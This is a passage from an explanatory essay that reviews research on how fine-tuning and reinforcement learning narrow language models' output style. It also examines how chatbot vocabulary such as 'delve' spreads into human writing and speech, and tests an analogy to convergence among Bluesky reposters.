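The effusive share rises slightly in the last column only because the shares must add up to 100 percent. In a real network, rewarding warm replies could also make effusive ones more likely, since both depend on the same weights. But the reward of 1 has no direct effect until the model writes an effusive reply. A sample of four replies contains no effusive ones 66 percent of the time, or 99.96 percent of the time if only one reply in 10,000 is effusive.

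The two methods also stop changing the model at different points. If the fine-tuning examples are 40 percent plain, 35 percent warm and 25 percent effusive, the training updates cancel out once the model produces that mix, which is more varied than the one it started with. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty keeps changing the model until every reply it still writes earns the same reward.

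A KL penalty stops the narrowing earlier, but often leaves little variety. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning with this penalty can greatly overrepresent what most raters prefer. Suppose a model uses two greetings equally often and 60 percent of raters prefer the first. Fine-tuning on each rater's preferred greeting leads to a 60–40 split, while reinforcement learning with a perfect reward model and a KL weight of 0.1 leads to 98–2.

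Fine-tuning can narrow a model just as much if the examples are narrow. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that when every prompt comes with a single correct answer, ideal fine-tuning produces a model that gives that answer with certainty.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made one of the first systematic comparisons in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. To measure variety, they had each model summarize each of 500 posts 16 times.

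After reinforcement learning, the 16 summaries of a post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference. The summaries had also improved, as judged by GPT-4.

When Kirk and colleagues took one summary from each post instead, the gap was much smaller. This comparison is more relevant to style, because a chatbot could answer each question in many different ways and still have a recognisable style, such as opening every answer with a compliment. Most later experiments measure only how much answers to the same prompt vary.

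The researchers also left the fine-tuned model unchanged and used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries. Variety across posts did not fall on the measures of wording and meaning, so using a reward model can't by itself explain the loss of variety. Raising the KL penalty reduced variety within posts further, which the formula for ideal training does not predict.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can remove variety that fine-tuning leaves in place. But the second model had both kinds of training, so the experiment doesn't show what an equal amount of each would do. The fine-tuning data also contained summaries by many Reddit users, which gave the model a wide range of styles to learn from.

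### Settling on one format

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) also controlled the initial training data, by training small models from scratch on mathematical text that included collections of worked problems in recognisable formats. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are in computer code, with different conventions, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary sentences. They then applied reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

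Training did not reward format itself, but within one pass through the problems, nearly all answers were in a single format. In one run, a model with 150 million parameters began with 62 percent of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 percent in the TinyGSM format, but the TinyGSM format became dominant.

The format that came to dominate wasn't always the most accurate one either. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, its format became dominant, although TinyGSM answers were more often right at the start. The model ended up less accurate than in the other run. A larger model, with a billion parameters, converged on ordinary sentences even though that had been its rarest format. A rare style can therefore become dominant, as the theory of approval predicts, but initial success rates don't reliably show which style will.

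A higher KL penalty preserved some answers in a second format at about the same accuracy, unlike in the summary experiment.

Zhao and colleagues also tested expert iteration, in which a model writes 64 answers to each problem and the researchers fine-tune on the correct ones after removing duplicates. This resembles fine-tuning a chatbot on the replies its users picked. The models trained with expert iteration shifted only mildly toward one format and remained less accurate than those trained with reinforcement learning.

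Both methods used the same problems, the same test of success and the model's own answers, so this comparison is fairer than most. Reinforcement learning narrowed the models more than expert iteration did. But each round of expert iteration started again from the original model, and Zhao and colleagues think this probably explains why its shift was mild. If each round had continued from the previous model, the changes might have accumulated.

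### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Newer evidence comes from Olmo 3, whose developers released versions from each stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 of these versions, all with 7 billion parameters. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

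| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of supplied answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. It does not use a separate reward model or new outputs from the model being trained.

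Most of the loss came from fine-tuning, which is the opposite of what the summary experiment would suggest. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples that two AI models had written. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a broader set of sources, which restored about 40 percent of the lost variety. Copying can therefore increase a model's variety, at least when earlier copying has reduced it.

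RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and kept nearly all its variety, perhaps because the training changed it little. On a set of school mathematics problems, RL-Zero models got 49 to 61 percent right on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the pretrained model and 93 percent for Think. On the same problems, the Instruct version's reinforcement learning stage removed 37 percent of the pretrained model's variety, the kind of loss that is obscured by averaging over 15 tasks.

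Some of the lost variety came from incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than 10 percent of the decline in variety remained on one programming test, but 83 percent remained on a test of following formatting instructions.

The results for wording were different. In creative writing, the Think version's stories became more alike in meaning while their vocabulary became more varied. Reinforcement learning then made wording more uniform on nearly all tasks, although it slightly increased the variety of meaning in the Think version. Reinforcement learning could therefore affect surface style more than the table suggests.

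Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found a similar pattern with 100 open-ended questions. Answers from Olmo 3 and another open model, Tülu 3, were already very similar after fine-tuning, and the later stages made them only modestly more similar. However, the paper reports more formatting, such as bold type, after reinforcement learning.

### The breadth of the examples

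The number of different examples can determine which method looks narrower. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares fine-tuning on one solution to each mathematics problem with fine-tuning on every available solution, an average of 23 per problem. With one solution per problem, reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuning on the first attempt and was competitive when the model had 8 or 32 attempts. With all the solutions, fine-tuning alone solved more problems within 8 or 32 attempts than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that the fine-tuned model had learned a wider range of approaches.

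An earlier comparison, *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), had a similar result. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on varied outside solutions both made a mathematics model's answers less varied, but reinforcement learning had a much larger effect.

The amount of fine-tuning also affects how much a model's output narrows. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), the entropy of a model's next-token predictions fell from 0.184 after moderate fine-tuning to 0.024 after excessive fine-tuning. The model became almost certain of each token, but its first-attempt accuracy rose only from 15.2 to 15.8 percent.

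Even broad data doesn't guarantee broad outputs. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning narrowed what several models generated. They attribute this to training that neglects rare patterns in the examples and makes models forget earlier knowledge. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, trained models on mathematics problems from a school curriculum and on teachers' comments on essays. The training added mainly surface variety to the outputs, without widening the range of what students were asked to do.

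A single example may also have much less effect than in the three-option calculation. Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor for each of five subjects to a fine-tuning set of about a thousand examples. When the metaphor used the image the model already favored for the subject, that image appeared in 48 to 92 percent of its later metaphors. When the metaphor used an image from outside the model's usual range, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't adopt it. Its metaphors for time still most often used a river.

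Fortier and colleagues found that five to seven copies of an unusual metaphor were enough to teach it to a model during fine-tuning. They nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning mostly reveals and amplifies patterns from pretraining. As evidence, they gave an untuned Llama model the opening "Sure! Happy to help." and asked it to complete a metaphor about time, and it chose a river in 87 percent of its completions. Because repetition can teach a model something new, their conclusion fits small doses of unusual text better than fine-tuning in general.

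### Headers, *delve into* and em dashes

The stylistic features people recognise as typical of AI writing are hard to trace to a stage of training. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) compared how often 24 features appeared in 1,000 outputs from each of 13 models and in large collections of mostly human text. On average, the models used headers about 169 times as often and *delve into* about 37 times as often, but semicolons only about 3 percent as often.

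Four of the models came in both a pretrained version and one trained to follow instructions. The table shows how often the average feature appeared, as a multiple of its rate in the comparison text.

| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-trained | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

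The evidence is too weak for Mahapatra's conclusion that this later training doesn't make the distortion worse. Mahapatra bases it on the lack of any statistically significant difference, but a test with so few, very uneven features can easily miss a real change, and the average rose in three of the four pairs. If the averages cover all 24 features, headers alone account for about 84 percent of the OLMo model's average of 104.6.

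The table can't separate the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning either, because it includes no model version from between the two stages. It does show that some of the style can be present before either stage. The highest rate of *delve into* came from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, which may have learned the phrase from chatbot text on the web. Genre also affects the comparison. Mahapatra notes that people mostly ask chatbots for explanations, which naturally contain more headers and lists than a general collection of text.

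In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write essays on ten everyday topics and counted em dashes and markdown, the symbols that produce headers, lists and bold type. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per thousand words, and Meta's two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. When told to write plain prose without markdown, GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per thousand words, whereas Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 9.1 to 0.2.

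Freeburg argues that models learn from markdown in their pretraining data to mark structure with dashes, and that "RLHF" then strengthens or weakens the habit. But Freeburg uses "RLHF" to mean all training after pretraining, including fine-tuning. The differences between companies' models could also come from their pretraining data.

Only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, was compared before and after instruction training. The pretrained version produced 4 em dashes and 28 markdown features in about 8,200 words, while the instruction-trained version produced no em dashes and 5 markdown features in about 9,200 words. Later training can apparently make a model's style plainer. But four em dashes are very few and could all have come from one essay. The markdown count also varied between tests. The same instruction-trained model used markdown more than three times as often in the twelve-model comparison.

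### Opinions in known proportions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the effects of the method from those of the data. They trained three pretrained models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, tend to answer differently. They varied the share of examples that matched one group's answers from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. They fine-tuned every model, then trained some further with DPO, GRPO or both.

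Training amplifies an imbalance if, for example, 70 percent of the examples reflect Democrats' answers but the trained model gives Democrats' answers to 85 percent of the questions. All five training sequences amplified the imbalance in their data on questions that the data covered. The two that ended with GRPO amplified it less than fine-tuning alone or the sequences that ended with DPO.

Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO learns less when most of a model's sampled answers are the same, because their rewards differ little. Fine-tuning on supplied answers doesn't have this limit. This difference may affect how easily developers can reverse a preference, since a model that no longer gives one group's answers can't earn rewards for them. A second round of fine-tuning with a roughly balanced mix of examples brought every model back to equal agreement with both groups. For some models, training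 sequences that included GRPO couldn't do this with any mix.

This best supports the human ordering, since supplied text produced more convergence on the majority than the models' own answers did. But choosing among listed opinions is very different from writing in a style. The gap also shrank when the models reasoned before answering, because their choices then stayed close to the proportions in the data.

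Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one end of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism, using fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning. All three methods made the favored side dominant, even on topics that training hadn't covered. The models also became worse at taking the other side when asked to. In the reinforcement learning runs, the researchers calculated the update over all the listed answers rather than a sample, so no answer could go unrewarded merely because the model hadn't produced it.

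### No fixed ordering

Neither method consistently narrowed models more in these experiments. Reinforcement learning narrowed them more when the alternative was fine-tuning on text from many people or on many solutions to a problem. Fine-tuning narrowed them more when its examples came from two AI models, and in the opinion experiment. None of the studies measured how far each method moves a model toward an amplified style across many prompts, which would be the closest match to the Bluesky analysis.

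The distinction between copying and producing also doesn't hold for chatbots fine-tuned on their own most-liked answers, because they are trained on text they produced, whereas Bluesky users repost what other people wrote. Under ideal conditions, repeated rounds of this fine-tuning lead to the same mix of outputs as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The human ordering therefore has no direct counterpart in these chatbots.

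## When users' tastes and writing adapt to the model

In the calculations so far, users' tastes stay the same however effusive a chatbot becomes. But people who read a chatbot's replies every day may come to prefer that style. They may also start writing in it, and developers may later train models on that writing.

Two mathematical models from 2026 each cover one of these possibilities. Researchers have also begun to measure how much of ChatGPT's vocabulary people have picked up.

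### Tastes that follow the model

Wei and colleagues describe each output by a list of features, such as how formal or poetic it is, and users' taste by a weight for each feature. The better an output's features match the weights, the higher its reward. Users pick outputs as before and the developer retrains the model on their picks. Users' taste then moves toward what the model now produces:

new taste = (1 − δ) × old taste + δ × average features of the model's outputs

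Here δ, between 0 and 1, is how quickly tastes adapt.

Suppose a chatbot writes 60 percent plain and 40 percent effusive replies, and users like both equally, with a weight of 0.5 on each. If tastes were fixed, the mix would stay at 60–40. With δ at 0.1, the weights shift to 0.51 for plain and 0.49 for effusive after one round, because users see more plain replies. That gives plain replies a small advantage in the next round, so users see even more of them. If users choose from many replies each time, the plain share reaches 80 percent after ten rounds and 96 percent after fifteen. If effusive replies had started at 60 percent, their share would have grown in the same way.

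An early lead can override what users originally wanted. Suppose users start out slightly preferring effusive replies, by 0.52 to 0.48. The chatbot would become entirely effusive if their tastes stayed fixed. But if their tastes adapt, they come to prefer plain replies after two rounds, and plain replies take over. A style now benefits from being common, as a song does from a visible lead in downloads.

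Wei and colleagues prove that when training uses only users' picks, every output has a possible end state in which the model produces only that output and users' taste matches it. But their proof that an output will reach that state requires a much bigger lead than 60–40. For two styles with no features in common, the proof applies only if one already makes up more than 87.5 percent of outputs and users' taste is already close to it. The example shows that a smaller lead can be enough, but the theorem doesn't establish how small it can be.

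### How original data changes the outcome

With enough original data in each round, there is only one end state, and the model and its users reach it from any starting point. For the range of rewards in the earlier example of plain, warm and effusive replies, the theorem limits users' picks to about 2.5 percent of the training data, compared with just under 4 percent when tastes are fixed. The limit doesn't depend on how quickly tastes adapt.

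The theorem's limit is probably far too cautious. In the two-style example, suppose the original data contains equal amounts of both styles. The theorem guarantees a single end state only if picks make up less than 0.3 percent of the training data. Solving the equations directly shows that an even mix is the only end state until picks make up about two thirds of the data. Above that, each style has an end state in which it dominates, and an early lead can determine which style does.

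Developers can also protect a style through their choice of original data, because the style can't fall below the share that data supplies. Wei and colleagues used this principle to keep four classes of picture above 8 percent.

### Tests on pictures and news

Wei and colleagues tested their model with simulated users. In each of 20 rounds, an image generator produced 10,000 pictures in the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and a formula selected 5,000 of them for training. When the simulated users initially liked only airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10 percent of the pictures to more than 95 percent. Cats came to dominate when the users initially liked only cats. When real pictures made up 90 percent of the training data, all classes stayed near 10 percent in both cases.

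The results show that different tastes lead to different outcomes, but they don't show whether an early lead among the outputs can become permanent, because all ten classes were about equally common at the start. Tastes also hardly changed. With δ at 0.01, at least 82 percent of the original taste remained after 20 rounds, so a theory with fixed tastes would have predicted nearly the same results. When the researchers raised δ to 0.3, the takeover was slower because users first got used to the variety of pictures they saw.

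The theorem doesn't explain the stable results either. The simulated users were so choosy that the theorem would apply only if their picks made up less than one ten-billionth of the training data, but their picks made up a tenth of it.

The text experiment used GPT-2 and news articles on four topics. After ten rounds of training only on texts that simulated users picked, more than 90 percent of the texts were about sports if those users had started out liking sports. The result was similar for users who liked science and technology. Including real articles in the training data limited this effect, but GPT-2 didn't reproduce its training data accurately. When 90 percent of that data was real articles split evenly among the topics, world news should have made up at least 22.5 percent of the output, but it made up only 12 percent. The experiment is indirect evidence about style because it concerned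 topics.

### Authors who write like the model

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model changes in people's writing instead of their tastes. Each author has a preferred style that never changes and a degree of conformity λ, which is how far the author moves from that style toward the model's. If the model stays the same, the author's writing settles at

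(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style

Suppose one author prefers to end 80 percent of their texts with a summary, and another prefers 20 percent. If the model ends 90 percent of its texts that way and both authors move halfway toward its rate, the first settles at 85 percent and the second at 55 percent.

Suppose the developer retrains the model on the two authors' writing. In the simplest case, the model's new rate is the average of the authors' current rates, and the authors adapt to it immediately.

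| Retraining rounds | Model | First author | Second author | Gap between authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.675 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| End state | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The model's rate ends at the average of the authors' preferred rates, regardless of where it started. But the gap between the rates in the authors' writing stays at 0.3, half the 0.6 between their preferred rates, because each author moves halfway toward the same model. Retraining therefore changes the norm the authors share without bringing them closer together.

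This holds only if everyone conforms equally. If the first author conformed by 90 percent and the second by 50, the gap would be 0.34 with the fixed model and 0.10 with the retrained one. If they swapped rates, the gap would be 0.02 with the fixed model and 0.10 with the retrained one. Retraining can therefore make authors more or less alike. Authors who resist the model also influence it more, because more of their own style goes into its training data.

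Personalised models can preserve differences between authors if each model learns from its own author's writing. In the example, the gap between the authors is the full 0.6 if each model learns only from its own author, and 0.4 if it learns equally from its author's writing and everyone's. If each model learns only from everyone's writing, the gap is 0.3, the same as with a shared model.

Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose how much to conform to the model. Sounding like the model may make their writing clearer to readers, but they lose some of their own voice and become harder to tell apart from others. A writer who conforms also makes everyone else less distinctive, and has no reason to take that into account. If clarity matters three times as much as either keeping one's voice or standing out, writers move 67 percent of the way toward the model, when 50 percent would be best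 for the group. If nobody values standing out, the amount writers choose is also best for the group.

The gap persists in this model because authors' preferences never change. If the two authors came to prefer their resulting rates, 0.65 and 0.35, and conformed halfway again, the gap would shrink to 0.15. The model also leaves out amplification, since the developer trains on everything authors write, whether or not anyone liked it. Wei and colleagues include users' picks but not their own writing.

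### ChatGPT's words in articles

The size of λ for real people is unknown, and written text is poor evidence of it because writers may paste in what a chatbot wrote. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found the word *underscores* in 0.8 percent of articles from the publisher MDPI in 2021 and in 22.8 percent in 2025. Such changes affect only a small part of the language. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found shifts in the use of slightly over a thousand words, out of tens of millions of distinct words in the articles it covers.

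Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, including news, essays and social media posts, in which variation in style dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared. The drop could have happened even if nobody's own way of writing had changed.

Chatbots may overuse these words because human raters preferred them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites research linking a Llama model's overused words to learning from human feedback. If people now use these words without a chatbot's help, a style that raters rewarded has spread to people who weren't raters.

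### ChatGPT's words in speech

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, expanded in 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had identified as spontaneous, because people can't paste text into an unscripted conversation. They compared each word that ChatGPT favors with a group of words it neither favors nor avoids. They weighted the group so that its combined use followed the same trend as the favored word's before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

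Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing *delve* was about 44 percent above the comparison, with an uncertainty range of 22 to 63 percent. It was about 30 percent higher in education and business podcasts, 9 percent higher in a general sample and 7 percent lower in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common relative to their comparisons, but only 13 of these increases were statistically convincing.

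*Underscore* became less common in these podcasts relative to its comparison, even though *underscores* spread widely in articles. Much of the change in articles therefore probably comes from people using chatbots to write, and is weak evidence about the words people choose for themselves.

ChatGPT may also favor words that were already becoming popular. To check this, Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on earlier dates and found no similar rise, so a gradual trend is an unlikely explanation. But the podcast data don't show how the words reached speakers, who may have picked them up from articles or from each other. The researchers also compared episodes from different months without following individual speakers, so a change in who was talking could have contributed to the rise.

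*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), a smaller study, partly addresses this by comparing equal numbers of episodes from the same 17 podcasts before and after 2022. In 22 million words of conversation, 20 words associated with AI became about 23 percent more common on average, while their synonyms barely changed. *Surpass* and *boast* more than doubled in frequency, but *crucial* and *realm* became significantly less common.

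Use of *delve* rose by 47 percent, which is one extra occurrence in about 730,000 words, or roughly 80 hours of talk. The change was too small to be statistically significant.

Some of the overall increase may have causes other than imitation. *Align* became more common, perhaps because podcasts about technology now discuss AI alignment. Lex Fridman's episodes also supplied about 21 percent of the words before 2022 and 31 percent afterwards, so that show's vocabulary had more effect on the later figures. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change.

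### From one conversation to the next

People adapt to chatbots while talking to them. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) studied real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages, using much the same measure that researchers had applied to Twitter replies. In English, users' average convergence score for function words was 0.035, within the range of 0.020 to 0.036 for people talking to people. ChatGPT's score was about twice as high, at 0.068. For nouns, ChatGPT converged on its users about three times as much as they converged on it.

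In *Will AI shape the way we speak?*, Székely, Miniota and Hejná (2025) pointed out that most studies of such adaptation had not tested whether people's normal speech changes after they stop talking to a machine. One precedent they cite is research in Glasgow that linked London features in people's pronunciation to how involved they were with the characters of the television soap opera *EastEnders*.

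Yakura and colleagues tested whether people keep using a chatbot's words for at least a few minutes after interacting with it. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each thing pictured, the chatbot used one of two names, such as *mug* or *cup*, chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

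Because the words were assigned at random, this is the best evidence that chatbots can change people's word choice. But participants were describing pictures for an imagined future player, so some may have kept a word because it had just worked in the game. A few minutes is also too short to show a change of habit, and choosing *mug* over *cup* is easier than adopting a whole style.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people who saw an AI suggestion wrote answers closer to it in wording, structure and sentiment, especially if the suggestion was a complete answer instead of an outline. The experiment doesn't show whether they would write that way later without help.

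### Measured and modelled steps

Users and a model keep changing each other only if several steps occur in sequence. Researchers have measured some of these steps, but not the ones that lock-in depends on.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Users' approval changes a model's style | Measured in Meta's test of hearts |
| People adopt a chatbot's words while using it | Measured in real conversations |
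| They keep using those words afterwards | Measured after three minutes, and inferred from podcasts |
| They come to prefer the chatbot's style | Only modelled |
| Their changed writing or taste alters later models | Only modelled |

Wei and colleagues support their assumption about taste with research on how AI affects writing, but people can use a style without liking it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Jaques and colleagues, 2026), one of the studies they cite, found that extensive use of a language model led to a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that took no side on the question. Yet heavy users were more likely to say that the writing was less creative and not in their own voice, which hardly suggests that their tastes had moved toward the model's.

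The later history of *delve* also conflicts with both mathematical models, in which people only ever move toward the AI model. Its use in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then dropped. In the last months of the data, which end in April 2026, it was 15 percent below the comparison in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below in the general sample. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. People may also have encountered it less often, because newer versions of ChatGPT use it less, but that alone would only bring its use back to normal. *Boast*, *meticulous* and *showcase*, which attracted less attention, have stayed more common.

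The two-style chatbot would behave very differently if users' tastes shifted at the same speed but away from whichever style was more common. If 60 percent of replies were plain at the start and users initially liked both styles equally, effusive replies would overtake plain ones in the ninth round and peak at about 55 percent. The lead would then switch back and forth, shrinking each time, until the two styles were equally common.

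## Does the analogy hold? The argument premise by premise

The argument that chatbots will go the way of Bluesky's reposters has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who repost amplified text come to write like it.
2. A model trained on amplified outputs is in the reposter's position.
3. Training does to the model what exposure and endorsement do to a person.
4. So the model will converge on the amplified style, as communities do.

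The first premise is uncertain, because Pal and colleagues found that heavier reposters on Bluesky wrote more like the feed but could not show that reposting had changed how they wrote. The conclusion could still be true for reasons unrelated to reposting. For example, Meta's assistant became more cheerful when Meta trained it to earn heart reactions.

### Who approves and who changes

Amplification involves someone who writes a text, someone who approves of it and, possibly, someone who writes differently afterwards.

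| Situation | Who writes the text | Who approves of it | Whose writing may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposting on Bluesky | Another user | The reposter | The reposter's |
| Getting likes for a post | The author | Readers | The author's |
| Training a chatbot on thumbs-up clicks | The model | Users | The model's |
| Training a model on upvoted web text | Other people or models | Readers | The model's |

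A reposter endorses a text, and any change appears in that same person's writing. When a chatbot is trained on thumbs-up clicks, it produces the text and other people's approval changes how the chatbot writes, so it is like an author who receives likes. The second premise is therefore wrong about the most direct way of training on approval.

The closest counterpart to a reposter is the *user* who clicks thumbs-up. If the Bluesky finding carries over to chatbots at all, people who click thumbs-up more often should later write more like the chatbot. The studies of ChatGPT's influence on articles and podcasts didn't examine how people rated its responses.

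A defender of the premise could answer that roles don't matter. Perhaps reposting is only a sign of heavy reading, and reading amplified text is what changes people. A model trained on upvoted web pages also takes in a lot of amplified text. This answer fits the last row of the table fairly well, but it likens the model to someone who silently reads other people's favorites, and the Bluesky data don't record such readers. It also gives endorsement no role in the explanation, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own outputs.

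Comparing the model to the author instead of the reposter also changes which human evidence is relevant. In the studies of outrage on Twitter and successful posts on Reddit, likes barely changed what people wrote. From these studies alone, one would expect approval to change a model's style only a little.

### One thousand liked replies and four learners

Suppose Ana has written 10,000 replies on an advice forum, of which 6,000 are plain, 3,000 warm and 1,000 effusive. Readers liked 1,000 of them, of which 360 were plain, 360 warm and 280 effusive. Effusive replies are 10 percent of what Ana wrote but 28 percent of what readers liked.

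Ben reposts all 1,000. If he then copied the style of a randomly chosen repost each time he wrote a post, 28 percent of his own posts would be effusive. He would probably keep much of his old style, so his share might not reach 28 percent. He also can't tell from his reposts that readers passed over 94 percent of the plain replies, because he sees only the replies they liked.

Ana also knows about the failures. An effusive reply is more than four times as likely to get a like as a plain one, so if she wanted only likes, she would write only effusive replies. But she can also see when effusiveness works, so she might congratulate someone warmly on a new job and answer a question about a funeral plainly.

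The third learner is a model that a developer fine-tunes on the 1,000 liked replies. With ideal training, 28 percent of the model's replies would be effusive, the same share as in the examples. The model also learns whatever else the examples have in common, such as their length and subjects.

The fourth is a model trained to score well with a reward model. A developer has to fit the reward model to the other 9,000 replies as well as the liked ones, because a reward model fitted only to liked replies could predict a like for everything. Suppose it learns to predict the right chance of a like for each style, which is 0.06, 0.12 and 0.28. If the chatbot starts from Ana's mix, ideal reinforcement learning with a KL weight of 0.1 makes 44 percent of its replies effusive. Without a KL penalty, it makes all of them effusive. The reward model also scores replies that nobody has written. If it gives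 a higher score to even more effusive replies, the chatbot can become more effusive than Ana ever was.

| Learner | What the learner has to go on | Share of effusive replies |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, who reposts | The 1,000 liked replies | 28% if he copies them in proportion |
| Ana, who wrote them | All 10,000 replies and their likes | 100% if she wants only likes, otherwise unknown |
| Fine-tuned model | The 1,000 liked replies | 28% |
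| Model trained with rewards | Predicted likes for anything it writes | 44% with a KL weight of 0.1, 100% without a penalty |

The fine-tuned model learns much the same thing as Ben, and the rewarded model much the same thing as Ana would if she cared only about likes. The second premise therefore fits fine-tuning on other people's popular text better than it fits reinforcement learning.

Even that depends on who wrote the replies. If a chatbot had written all 10,000 and the developer fine-tuned it on the ones users liked, it would be like an author who rereads only past successes. After one round, 28 percent of its replies would be effusive. If users kept liking each style at the same rate, a second round would raise the share to 55 percent. By contrast, Ben's reposting makes his feed more effusive only if Ana notices it.

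### Group identity and deliberate divergence

One objection to the third premise, that training works on a model as exposure and endorsement work on a person, is that people can decide not to sound like what they read or hear. The Welsh learners chose not to sound like a speaker they heard, and podcasters may have deliberately avoided *delve*. A model in training has no such choice, because a gradient step raises the probability of a rewarded reply regardless of who rewarded it.

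The people around the model can, though. If users get sick of effusive replies, they stop rewarding them, and the model's style changes too. Developers can also act before users do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, takes an idea from population genetics to predict how behaviors will spread:

growth per batch = learning constant × how common the behavior is × its advantage in reward

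The developers used such predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed needless markdown and heavy use of templates. A related equation predicted how much each part of the reward would rise in training. Across 318 training runs, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. That is a good result for predicting rewards, but it doesn't measure how accurately the method predicts any one habit of style.

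Models can therefore move away from a popular style, but only if their developers notice it and decide that the models should diverge. A few developers make that decision for every conversation, whereas any member of a forum can resist a fashion at any time.

### Many people growing alike or one model narrowing

When a community converges, differences between people shrink, but each person's own writing can stay varied. Suppose ten writers' shares of effusive posts range from 5 to 95 percent, and all ten move to 50 percent. Each of them still writes in both styles. A model that goes from 50 to 95 percent effusive, by contrast, has lost variety in its own writing.

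This narrowing can remove expressions that nobody disliked. According to the mathematical analysis in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), reinforcement learning can discourage a correct way of expressing a solution if it is less general than the alternatives, which the model then uses instead. In a community, however, a few stubborn members can keep such an expression in use.

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution, makes the difference more exact. It splits the change in a population's average into two parts:

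change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) + average of (*w* × Δ*z*)

Here *z* is how much of the trait a member has, and *w* is the factor by which that member's share of the population grows. The covariance part, called selection, is positive if members with more of the trait gain share. The second part, called transmission, covers changes in the trait itself, Δ*z*. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) applies the equation to human groups.

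Suppose 40 of the 100 people in a forum write in lower case and the rest use capitals. If 20 of those who use capitals leave, the lower-case share rises to 50 percent through selection, or sorting, even though nobody has changed how they write. If 10 of them switch to lower case instead, the share also rises to 50 percent, but through transmission. The claim that reposting changes people is about transmission.

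Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the same equation for reinforcement learning in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. Their population consists of pairs of a prompt and a reply. Training makes some replies more common and others rarer, but it doesn't alter any of them. A lower-case reply stays in lower case, so the transmission term is zero for features of the text. By this accounting, the change in a model's replies is more like sorting than like a person picking up a new style.

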